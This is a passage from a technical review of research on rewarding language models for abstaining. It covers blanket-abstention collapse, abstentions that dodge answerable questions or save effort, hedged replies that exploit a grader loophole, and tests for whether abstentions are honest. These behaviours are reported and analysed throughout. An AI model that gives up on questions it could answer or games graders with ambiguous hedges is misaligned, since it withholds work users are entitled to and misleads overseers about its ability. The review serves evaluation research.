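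Llama also abstained more on questions it was less likely to get right. Wei and colleagues separately analyzed CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. When trained with a three-outcome reward and given documents, Llama abstained on 84.5% of these and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the version trained with a right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time. On questions that name the candidates, such as which of two things is larger, the three-outcome version abstained only 14.6% of the time. This agrees with the break-even rule, because a random guess between two candidates earns an average reward of 0.5, the same as abstaining.

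#### Adding labels for what the model knows

Wei and colleagues tested rewarding abstention only when the model can't answer. They labeled a training question as out of reach if the model had failed it in all 256 attempts. On those questions, an abstention scored 1 and any other response scored −1. The other questions kept the usual scoring. The table gives averages for Llama with documents.

| Reward | Labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
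|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | no | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Right or wrong only | yes | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7% |
| Three-outcome | no | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Three-outcome | yes | 42.1% | 18.9% | 39.0% |

The labels helped when the reward otherwise gave no credit for abstaining, but they made the three-outcome reward slightly worse. The way the labels work suggests two reasons. They miss questions the model has only a slim chance of answering correctly, which a fixed credit already covers. They also go out of date, so if the model learns to answer a labeled question during training, its correct answer still scores −1.

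The choice of grader mattered far more than the labels. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a program that compared strings, the trained Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. With the language model as grader, it had abstained on 24% and got 57% right. The program rejected many right answers because they were worded differently from the reference. Training depends on accuracy as measured by the grader, and string matching had probably pushed that far below 0.5.

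#### A reward that pays fully for abstaining

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with no separate value for abstentions. A program retrieves web pages related to the response, and a language model checks whether they contradict it. The response earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. An "I don't know" contains no claim that a page could contradict, so it earns as much as a right answer (c = 1).

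When abstaining earns the same reward as a correct answer, a model should abstain unless it is certain, by the break-even rule. Godin and colleagues' knowledge graph system learned to abstain every time under equal rewards, but Chen and colleagues' models didn't. With Qwen3-8B, wrong answers on two short-answer tests fell from 60.6% to 27.6% on average when the prompt asked the model to admit ignorance. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt asked for a best guess, so it hadn't lost what it knew.

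Several features of the training probably limited abstention. Chen and colleagues relied on a KL anchor to preserve right answers and stopped training if any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained to begin with, even when told it could, so there were few abstentions to reinforce. When a group contains only right answers and abstentions, every response earns 1 and the model doesn't change. The reward therefore moves a model toward abstaining only on questions it sometimes gets wrong. Attempting a hard question still earns no more than abstaining, so a developer who removed the anchor or trained for much longer would risk the predicted collapse.

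### Why the same credit gives different results

At c = 0.5, these models abstained on 6% to 96% of questions. Most of that spread disappears once the results are sorted by each model's accuracy when it answers all or nearly all questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy when answering | Abstained at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, MATH, after fine-tuning to abstain | 27% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions, no documents | 29% | 69% |
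| Llama 3.1-8B, factual questions, no documents | 37% | 49% |
| Granite 2B, medical exam | 47% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions, with documents | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, factual questions, with documents | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B, medical exam | 68% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, competition mathematics | 89% | 6% |

None of the papers makes this comparison, and it is rough because Jha and colleagues measured accuracy on the medical exam before training, while the figures from Wei and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues come from models trained without credit for abstaining. The pattern is still strong enough that a developer can estimate how a credit will affect abstention by first measuring how often the model is right.

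Granite's result on the medical exam doesn't fit well. It abstained on 78% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B with documents was about as accurate and abstained on only 48%. Their similar average accuracy may hide a difference in how the chances of a correct answer are spread across questions. A model with documents can be nearly certain to be right if they contain the answer and have little chance if they don't. On a multiple-choice exam, more of the questions may have middling chances close to the credit, so a small shift could turn many answers into abstentions. No study here measured this spread directly.

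The studies' results also differ at high credits. At a credit of about 0.9, Bottman and Oblomkov's model abstained on practically everything, while Mohamadi and colleagues' model still answered two thirds of its competition problems. Mohamadi's model was larger and already right nearly 90% of the time without a penalty, so it needed only a small improvement to make answering worthwhile. Both teams left out the division by the group's standard deviation, so that can't explain the difference.

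Most of these models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and leading systems are far more capable. The largest model tested was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, in a run by Wei and colleagues. Its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% with prompting alone to 18.2%, and its right answers rose from about 56% to 58%. Larger models may be better at choosing when to abstain, but one run at that size is weak evidence.

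The tasks were also short. In nearly all the experiments, the model read one question, reasoned for at most a few thousand words and gave one final answer, which the grader could check against a reference. A model that spends hours repairing software can finish part of the work or discover halfway through that it is stuck, and these experiments don't show how much credit it should get for stopping at that point.

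## How abstention becomes a dodge

An abstention is a dodge when the model's chance of answering correctly was above the break-even probability. At c = 0.2, "I don't know" is a dodge if the model had a 50% chance of being right, but not if it had a 10% chance. The break-even rule never favors a dodge, because answering would score higher on average. Training can still produce dodges, either because the model learns to abstain on hard questions and carries the habit over to easy ones, or because the reward discourages it from attempting long solutions.

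### How hard questions affect easy ones

Che and colleagues explain how a model can drift into blanket abstention, where it abstains on nearly every question. Suppose four out of five training questions are hard and the rest are easy. The model has a 25% chance of answering a hard question correctly and a 95% chance for an easy one, and abstaining earns c = 0.82. It should answer only the easy questions. If training could adjust the chance of answering separately for each question, the model would end up close to that policy. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so part of what it learns from the hard ones is a general tendency to abstain.

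If the model starts out equally likely to answer every question, the push on this shared tendency is proportional to the average of p − c:

0.8 × (0.25 − 0.82) + 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.82) = −0.456 + 0.026 = −0.43

The hard questions push the model toward abstaining more than 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it toward answering, so it starts abstaining on both.

A developer might expect the KL anchor to hold the model near its starting point. For a single question, the combined push on the log-odds of answering is

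h × (1 − h) × [(p − c) + β × (fall in log-odds since the start)]

where h is the chance of answering and β is the anchor's strength. The factor h × (1 − h), which falls toward zero as the model stops answering, multiplies the anchor's pull as well as the push from the reward, so both fade together.

The anchor's total penalty for blanket abstention is also limited. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the penalty is about 0.11 at β = 0.05, the top of the typical range, while never answering raises the average reward in the example by about 0.38. A bonus for varied responses fades in the same way as the anchor. Che and colleagues find that a reversed KL term, which averages over the starting model's responses instead of the trained model's, would keep the model answering some of the time, but standard training doesn't use it.

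In their analysis, the collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it. The most important is that the model's average accuracy is below the credit for abstaining, so answering everything earns less on average than abstaining on everything. The model's tendency to answer or abstain must also be shared across questions, with only a limited signal to separate easy questions from hard ones. Finally, the model must be able to choose to abstain during training, which is why Che and colleagues would have it report its confidence instead.

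Meeting the first condition does not guarantee a lasting collapse. Che and colleagues simulated a model with a 90% chance of being right on some questions and 20% on others, for an average of 55%. With a credit of 0.5 for abstaining, the model learned the best policy. With credits between 0.55 and about 0.78, it still answered at least some questions early in training. With a credit of 0.82, it was abstaining on every question after 10,000 units of training time, although the best policy would have answered 47% of them.

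A small credit is therefore safer, but not on every question set. At c = 0.2, any set on which the model averages more than 20% fails the first condition. A very hard set can still meet it, such as one where the model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on nine questions out of ten and a 90% chance on the tenth, for an average of 10.8%.

| Policy | Average score at c = 0.2 | Average score at c = 0.1 |
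|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Abstain on everything | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Answer only the easy tenth | 0.27 | 0.18 |

At c = 0.2, the shared tendency moves toward abstaining, and at c = 0.1 it moves very slightly toward answering. These are predictions from Che and colleagues' analysis, since they did not test credits this small on a language model.

Many question sets are hard enough for this problem to matter when abstaining earns more credit. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to giving half credit for abstaining (c = 0.5). When the test launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. The others gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though they could leave questions blank.

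### Dodging questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short trivia questions. Of the training questions, 80% were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. They deducted 4.5 points for each error, equivalent to c = 0.82. The model began each response with a marker for answering or refusing, and refusing ended the response, so the researchers could read its exact chance of answering. They trained without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so that step can't explain the result.

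They then measured the chance of answering on 500 easy questions held out of training. They also ran a control in which the hard questions contributed nothing to the reward signal. The control kept the anchor term for those questions and used the same random choices.

| Model and training | Median chance at the start | After 10 steps | At the end (8,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, all questions (3 runs) | 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.008 | below 0.00002 |
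| 1.5B, control (3 runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, all questions (1 run) | 0.555 | near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, control (1 run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The 1.5B model could still answer the questions correctly. Che and colleagues made it answer each question 256 times at several points in training, and it was right 94% to 97% of the time on average. At step 10, when it was abstaining on almost every question, its accuracy was still reliably above the break-even point on at least 486 of the 500 questions in every run. By the definition above, nearly all these abstentions were dodges.

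Removing the hard questions' reward signal in the control runs prevented the collapse every time, which is strong evidence that those questions caused it. At the end of training, the update from the reward was zero in the collapsed model, and the update from the anchor was practically zero. In a control run at the same step, the update from the reward was still large.

The 7B model started out less overconfident. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer, and it still collapsed into abstaining within ten steps. Its median chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. In Che and colleagues' theory, the model escapes by slowly learning to separate easy questions from hard ones, until the few answers it still gives are mostly right and answering again earns more reward than abstaining.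 The median returned to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. This was a single run, and the 1.5B model showed no recovery over the same number of steps.

A developer watching the average reward could easily miss such a collapse. In the example with c = 0.82, answering everything earns 0.39 on average and abstaining on everything earns 0.82, so the reward more than doubles as the model stops answering. Answering only the easy questions would earn about 0.85, only slightly more than abstaining on everything. Average reward rose early in training in two of the three 1.5B runs, and the third collapsed before the measurement period ended. The developer would notice the problem much sooner by tracking the share of easy questions the model answers.

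Che and colleagues built their question mix to meet the first condition, and they tested one family of models on short trivia questions. They also required the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, which may have made the collapse unusually fast. But blanket abstention also happens without that format. Bottman and Oblomkov's model worked through each GSM8K problem before its final line and still collapsed at c = 0.9.

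### Why KARL's developers saw a collapse and TruthRL's did not

In *KARL*, the paper behind the two-stage training method mentioned earlier, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that abstention could also take over at a credit of 0.5. In a pilot study, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. With a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions soon disappeared and accuracy rose, but with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, abstentions increased rapidly while accuracy fell.

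Gao and colleagues also sampled eight responses to each question from Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, and looked at the groups that could affect abstention in training. Most contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, any credit for abstaining makes the model more likely to abstain, and they conclude that it gets stuck abstaining before it can learn to find more right answers. But a model should learn to abstain on questions it can't answer. The harm comes when it also learns to abstain on other questions. Che and colleagues' control shows this happening, but the group counts don't.

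Accuracy explains much of the difference between the two models. Before training, Llama was right on about 41% of the questions it answered. That is below the 0.5 credit for abstaining, so abstaining on everything would have scored better than answering everything. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, it got 56% right, and answering everything would have scored better. This supports Gao and colleagues' decision to improve accuracy before teaching the model to abstain. The same approach would have helped Qwen less, since right-or-wrong training raised its accuracy only to 37%. With the three-outcome reward, Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions and Llama on 54%.

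The number of questions per update also mattered. With 64 questions, the model quickly abstained on everything and stopped learning, because every response in a group then earned the same reward. With 128 or 256, accuracy still dropped early, but less severely. Smaller batches make each update noisier and give more updates from the same data, and the experiment did not separate these effects. Gao and colleagues used 19,200 training questions, enough for at most 300 updates. If their model took as long to start recovering as Che and colleagues' 7B model did, training would end long before the recovery began.

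Wei and colleagues had used the same payoffs in TruthRL, also with Llama 3.1-8B, without a total collapse. Che and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that at an error penalty of 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't move the break-even point. That removes one source of error, but it can't prevent a collapse on its own, because Gao and colleagues' model abstained on everything in one setting with the same penalty.

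The second explanation is that TruthRL's training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them scored better than abstaining. This is plausible for the runs with retrieved documents, because models trained there on a right-or-wrong reward got about half the questions right. It fits the runs without documents less well. Accuracy there was well below 50%, but the models trained with the three-outcome reward still answered many questions. Those models may have been better at telling easy questions from hard ones than the theory assumes, or training may have ended before they began abstaining on everything.

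Finally, Che and colleagues point out that reward also rises in the early stage of a collapse, so rising reward in a short run doesn't rule one out. This is a fair warning, but Wei and colleagues also reported how often their models answered, and those figures show that the models had not collapsed by the end of training.

### Does the habit spread to other subjects?

Gao and colleagues trained only on NaturalQuestions but tested the models on five other datasets, so their results show whether learned abstention carries over to other datasets. The table compares each model before and after training on the three-outcome reward. The prompt already allowed the model to abstain before training. The columns for lost right answers show the fall in right answers divided by the rise in abstentions.

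| Test | Llama abstained, before and after | Right answers lost per 100 added abstentions | Qwen abstained, before and after | Right answers lost per 100 added abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (training subject) | 6.0%, 53.6% | 8 | 32.5%, 83.0% | 22 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 1.3%, 32.3% | 33 | 17.0%, 52.2% | 30 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.3%, 57.0% | 30 | 21.8%, 67.8% | 39 |
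| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 0.3%, 18.1% | 55 | 0.9%, 8.2% | 60 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 2.1%, 28.1% | 42 | 5.8%, 15.6% | 61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.5%, 3.0% | none | 0.5%, 3.0% | 24 |

Abstention clearly spread to biomedical questions, where Llama went from almost never abstaining to abstaining more than half the time. It also became less selective outside the training subject. At c = 0.5, replacing answers with abstentions raises the score only if fewer than 50 of every 100 would have been right. Both models lost well under 50 correct answers per 100 extra abstentions on NaturalQuestions, but slightly more than 50 on ARC-Challenge, so the extra abstentions there did not raise the average score. These ratios are rough, because training also changed the answers to questions the models still attempted.

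Abstention hardly spread to GSM8K. High accuracy doesn't explain this, because before training both models were about as accurate on ARC-Challenge as on GSM8K, and abstention did spread to ARC-Challenge. Gao and colleagues did not test programming, long written answers or ordinary conversation, so their results can't show whether a model trained on trivia would also start declining those tasks.

The abstention figures also include some attempted answers, because a program counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention. In one ARC-Challenge question, farmers hunt the hawks that eat their chickens, and the right answer is that mice and rats increase. The trained Llama replied that the chicken population would probably grow but that it didn't know the exact outcome, so the program counted the reply as an abstention.

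Gao and colleagues adopted this rule to prevent a different dodge. When a language model graded replies as right, wrong or abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous replies that exploited the hedging loophole described earlier.

### Abstaining to save effort

A model can also learn to skip questions because answering them takes too much work. Developers may subtract points for long responses to save computing time. If a solution loses k points for length and abstaining at once loses none, answering earns p − k on average and abstaining earns c, so answering scores higher only when p is above c + k. With c = 0.2 and a penalty of 0.15 for a long solution, the break-even probability rises from 0.2 to 0.35. A model with a 0.3 chance of answering correctly then earns 0.15 on average if it answers and 0.2 if it abstains.

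| Solution | Chance of being right | Cost | Average reward for answering | Best choice at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 | answer |
| Long | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | abstain |
| Very long | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | abstain |

The model would attempt the short problem, where it is least likely to be right, and skip the very long one, where it is most likely to be right. Its abstentions would then depend on the length of the solution as much as on doubt about the answer. If the computing time justifies the length penalty, skipping the long problem is sensible, though "I don't know" gives the wrong reason. If the developer only wanted to discourage rambling, the penalty has accidentally had the same effect as raising the credit for abstaining. Lowering that credit to 0.05 would restore the intended break-even point for solutions with a penalty of 0.15, but for those with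 a penalty of 0.02 the break-even point would fall to 0.07, which would encourage poor guesses.

A limit on length can have the same effect, as it may have had in Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzle experiment.

Abstaining at the start also throws away information. Suppose the first third of the long solution costs 0.05 and shows whether the method works. There is a 40% chance that it does, which raises the chance of a right answer to 0.7, and otherwise the chance drops to about 0.03. The model can pay for the first third, finish if the method works and take the credit if it doesn't. On average it then earns

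−0.05 + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.10) + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.31

compared with 0.2 for abstaining at once and 0.15 for always finishing. The best policy is to start the problem and stop if the attempt is failing.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of stopping. A model scores 1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed abstention credit for stopping at any point in its reasoning. It stops once its chance of eventually being right, given the reasoning so far, falls below that credit. The paper proves that if those chances are known exactly, this rule never scores worse on average than always finishing or than deciding from the question alone. It can score worse than a single check at a later point, because a solution that looks bad early on may recover.

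The reward does not penalize length, so a long solution with a good chance of success is always worth continuing. Stopping is useful when the model's reasoning shows that it will probably fail, but it is a dodge if the solution still has a good enough chance of success.

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule with a small network that reads the model's internal state after each token and estimates the chance of a right answer. They set the stopping threshold to produce a chosen abstention rate. On competition problems from OlympiadBench, Phi-3-mini got 16% right when it finished every solution. When the rule stopped 90% of the solutions, 64% of the rest were right. The best method that used only the question reached 34%, so the partial reasoning predicted success much better than the question did. At this abstention rate, most stops came early, on average within the first 15% of the solution.

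Judging from these results, about 11% of the stopped solutions would have been right. Phi-3-mini would have solved 16 of every 100 competition problems if it had finished every solution. The 10 solutions that the program let the model finish included about 6.4 of those, so the 90 that the program stopped included about 9.6.

| Model and problems, with 90% stopped | Right if it always finishes | Right among finished solutions | Right among stopped solutions, had they continued |
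|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, OlympiadBench | 16% | 64% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 43% | 91% | 38% |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 87% | 99% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 88% | 99% | 87% |

At c = 0.2, stopping on 90% of problems would raise Phi-3-mini's average score on OlympiadBench from 0.16 to about 0.24. It would lower Qwen's from 0.43 to about 0.27, and on GSM8K most of the stops would be dodges. The researchers chose the 90% rate themselves, and a credit of 0.2 would not lead to that many stops on GSM8K. But accuracy on finished solutions rose in all four cases, so that measure alone isn't enough to distinguish useful stopping from dodging.

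Davidov and colleagues applied their rule to finished models and did not train any on the stopping reward. They showed that a program can recognize many failing solutions early, but they did not test whether a model rewarded for stopping would learn to do the same. They also did not penalize length, so their results don't show whether a model would learn to skip long problems it could solve.

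## How to test whether abstentions are honest

An abstention rate doesn't show whether the model would have got the skipped questions right or wrong. To find out, an evaluator has to make the model answer them. A full test has five steps.

1. Ask every question in the normal way, and record the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.
2. Ask the skipped questions again without the option to abstain, and sample many answers to each. This is the forced-answer test.
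3. Compare the success rate on each skipped question with the abstention credit c. If the rate is above c, the abstention was a dodge.
4. Repeat the test on easy questions, which the model always got right before training.
5. Test the model on questions that have no answer, where it should abstain.

The first step needs all three shares, since accuracy alone favors guessing and the error rate alone favors abstaining.

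The evaluator also has to recognize abstentions reliably. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four small open models, each at three stages of post-training. For three of the four, a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence missed nearly every abstention that a language-model grader found. On 240 replies with carefully checked labels, the grader matched 97% of the labels and the program matched 84%.

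For the second step, *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to require an answer. It takes one forced answer per skipped question, which is enough to estimate average accuracy on those questions but not to identify which abstentions were dishonest.

With 20 samples and c = 0.5, an abstention on a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right will look like a dodge less than 2% of the time. At a 45% chance, this will happen about a quarter of the time, but the mistake matters little because 45% is so close to the credit for abstaining. To call a particular abstention a dodge, an evaluator could require at least 15 right answers out of 20, which a model with exactly a 50% chance would reach only 2% of the time. Che and colleagues applied a similar standard to their 256 samples per question.

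Some of the "easy" questions in the fourth step may only look easy. If the starting model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get all eight samples right about 6% of the time. The evaluator should therefore check the selection by drawing fresh samples from the starting model. The evaluator should also force the trained model to answer these questions, because it may have lost the ability to answer some of them, in which case it is right to abstain.

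### A worked example

Suppose a model receives credit c = 0.5 for each abstention. It answers 700 of 1,000 questions, 490 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 300. When forced to answer those 300, it gets 30% right on average. The abstentions seem justified because this accuracy is below the credit, but the average could come from two very different groups of questions.

| Skipped questions | Number | Chance of being right | Expected right | Expected wrong |
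|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 75 | 96% | 72 | 3 |
| Rarely right | 225 | 8% | 18 | 207 |
| All | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |

The 75 abstentions in the first row are dodges, because the model would have answered 72 of those questions correctly and only 3 incorrectly. Answering them would have raised its average score from 0.64 to about 0.67.

If the model instead had a 30% chance of being right on every skipped question, no abstention would be a dodge. Forcing one answer per question can't distinguish this case from the one in the table, since both give about 90 right answers. Forcing two answers per question can, because the model would get about 71 questions right both times with the groups in the table, compared with 27 if every question had a 30% chance.

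The evaluator can summarize the results with two measures. The first is the share of abstentions that were warranted, meaning the success rate on the question was no higher than c. Here it is 225/300, or 75%. The second is the share of would-be errors that the model avoided by abstaining. It would have made 210 errors on the skipped questions and made 210 on the others, so it avoided 210/420, or 50%. Abstaining on 300 questions at random would have avoided 30%.

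A model needs to do well on both measures, because it could score 100% on the first by abstaining only on one question it had no chance of answering correctly, and 100% on the second by never answering.

Moon's results suggest that averages hide dodges in real models. The prompts stated the credit for abstaining and told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At c = 0.5, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 trivia questions. When forced to answer those 483, it was right 32% of the time, an average that makes the abstentions look sensible.

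Moon also tested all 12 model versions with an outside program that released a forced answer only when the model's estimate of its chance of being right, corrected using labeled questions, was above 0.5. On average the program answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models on their own answered 7%. Many of the questions the models skipped were therefore worth answering. The labeled questions came from the same question set as the test, which favors the program. When Moon took them from a different set, the program's advantage sometimes disappeared.

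### Better judgment or just more caution

A model can make fewer errors by answering less often, without getting any better at choosing which questions to skip. An accuracy-coverage curve distinguishes greater caution from better choices. It plots the share of answers that are right against coverage, the share of questions the model answers. A model that only becomes more cautious moves along its curve, usually toward lower coverage and higher accuracy. If the model gets better at choosing which questions to skip, the curve rises, because more of its answers are right at the same coverage.

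The table shows several points for the worked example.

| Which questions the model answers | Coverage | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 58% |
| A random 700 | 70% | 58% |
| The 700 it chose | 70% | 70% |
| Those 700 and the 75 it dodged | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| The best possible 700 | 70% | 83% |

The model chose which questions to answer better than chance, since it got 70% right instead of the 58% expected from random choice at the same coverage. Answering the 75 questions it dodged would raise both coverage and accuracy. More caution normally raises accuracy but lowers coverage, so a change that improves both must come from choosing questions better.

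Knowing more also raises a model's accuracy-coverage curve. An evaluator should therefore compare two models' accuracy when they answer every question before concluding that the one with the higher curve is better at judging when to abstain.

To find several points on the curve, Pan and colleagues used four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. They also calculated a Refusal Index ("refusal" here means abstention), which is the rank correlation between a question's chance of an abstention and its chance of a wrong answer. The index is high if a model abstains more often on the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and near zero if its abstentions are unrelated to difficulty. Across five models, the abstention rate varied between prompts by 39% of its average and the index by only 9%, so the prompts mostly changed how often the models abstained rather than how well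 their abstentions matched their likely errors.

Models that knew more didn't necessarily have better judgment either. Among the 16 tested, accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about a quarter of the differences in index scores. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

Measuring the index takes only one forced answer per skipped question, but a single answer to each can't reveal a group of easy questions among those skipped. In the worked example, Pan and colleagues' formula gives about 0.55 whether the skipped questions fall into two groups or each have a 30% chance of being answered correctly.

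Moon compared the models' own choices of which questions to answer with the outside program's choices at equal coverage and found no clear difference in accuracy. The program's better score at c = 0.5 therefore probably came from answering more questions, not from choosing them better. The comparison was limited to low coverage, since the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions.

Moon's prompts also show that a high abstention rate can be weak evidence of honesty. With a stated credit of 0.75, adding the line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the credit from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models abstained on a question at one credit but answered it at a higher one. A model that followed the rule and had fixed beliefs would never do this. These reversals affected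 between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the model.

### Questions with no answer

Forced answers can't test abstention on questions that have no right answer, so the evaluator needs a separate set of unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, uncertainty about an answer helps to detect wrong answers, but separating answerable from unanswerable questions requires a different signal, so success on one kind of question doesn't guarantee success on the other.

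*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known collection of such questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, don't make clear what the user wants or leave out necessary facts, such as a dog's weight when asking how much of a drug to give it. The datasets also include answerable questions, so a model can't do well on every measure by always abstaining.

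Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another that simulates medical consultations. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The language model that judged the replies was right 88% of the time in a manual check, so small differences between models are unreliable.

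The models in that study are from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones show some of the same weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 robot instructions, each with an image, that called for abstention. The models abstained between 9% and 39% of the time. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size made little difference, and more reasoning led to fewer abstentions.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on multiple-choice science questions, with the right answer either among the options or replaced by a wrong one. When the right answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models. The differences in abstention between these models are therefore due far more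 to general caution than to noticing that the answer is missing.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on satellite images and shows why an evaluation of abstention should include answerable questions. The models can use tools and may reply that the evidence is insufficient. The table gives their abstentions on three types of question.

| Model | Recognition questions | Computable questions | Insufficient evidence |
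|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 0.0% | 35 of 36 runs |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.6% | 0.0% | 35 of 36 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.8% | 0.7% | 36 of 36 runs |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.2% | 41.4% | 33 of 36 runs |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5 of 36 runs |

The first four models have similar results in the last column, but GPT-6 Astra also abstained on more than a third of the recognition questions. It made a median of two tool calls before abstaining, and in most cases it didn't view an image. It worked longer on the recognition questions it answered. This looks like abstaining to save effort, though only a forced-answer test could show that it would have answered correctly.

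An evaluator can sharpen the contrast between answerable and unanswerable questions by pairing them. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) pairs school mathematics problems with versions that lack necessary information, which keeps their difficulty as similar as possible. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports separate measures for answerable and unanswerable questions. It also removes "I don't know" from the options of an older multiple-choice test, because that option technically gives every question a right answer.

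Most of these tests still treat every answerable question as one the model should answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AbstentionBench doesn't distinguish unanswerable problems from problems that are merely too hard for the model. The paper's model also abstains on problems that are too hard for it, which lowers its precision, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Those abstentions may be warranted under the break-even rule, so low precision doesn't prove that the model is dodging, though it is a reason to run a forced-answer test.

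### What forced answers can't show

Removing the option to abstain may change which answer a model gives, as well as whether it gives one. Moon compared the questions the models skipped with those they would have skipped if they had followed their own estimates of being right. The models gave up about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by following those estimates. But some answers changed between prompts, and two ways of adjusting for this gave about 1 and 15 instead of 7. A model forced to answer may also reason longer or make more tool calls than it normally would, so an evaluator should record both.

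A model can have a high success rate without knowing the answer. On a four-option question with a credit of 0.2, abstaining counts as a dodge even for a model that knows nothing, because a blind guess earns more on average. The label is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. Even a model that does know the answer may have sincerely underestimated its chance of being right.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to distrust a model's stated confidence as a way to separate honest mistakes from dishonest ones. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without being told that they would later have to choose whether to stand by their answers. They were then given their own answers again and decided whether to show them to a user or say "I don't know".

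Kumaran used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted each outcome. For correctness, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.16 higher for the later decision than for correctness, averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt.

Part of that gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence rating is below some cutoff. The rating would then predict abstention perfectly even if it hardly tracked correctness. To check this, Kumaran used the probabilities that four models without step-by-step reasoning gave to the answer options. These probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did. After Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the probabilities explained, the rest still predicted abstention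 (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

The ratings still predicted correctness better than chance. But if a model abstains and then reports low confidence, both may reflect the same readiness to abstain, so the report is weak evidence that the abstention was honest. In Moon's experiment, stated confidence was less closely tied to abstention. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it wasn't. They decided whether to answer without first seeing their own answer, which may explain the weaker link.

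### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. Since a probe doesn't rely on what the model writes, it might reveal knowledge that the model withholds.

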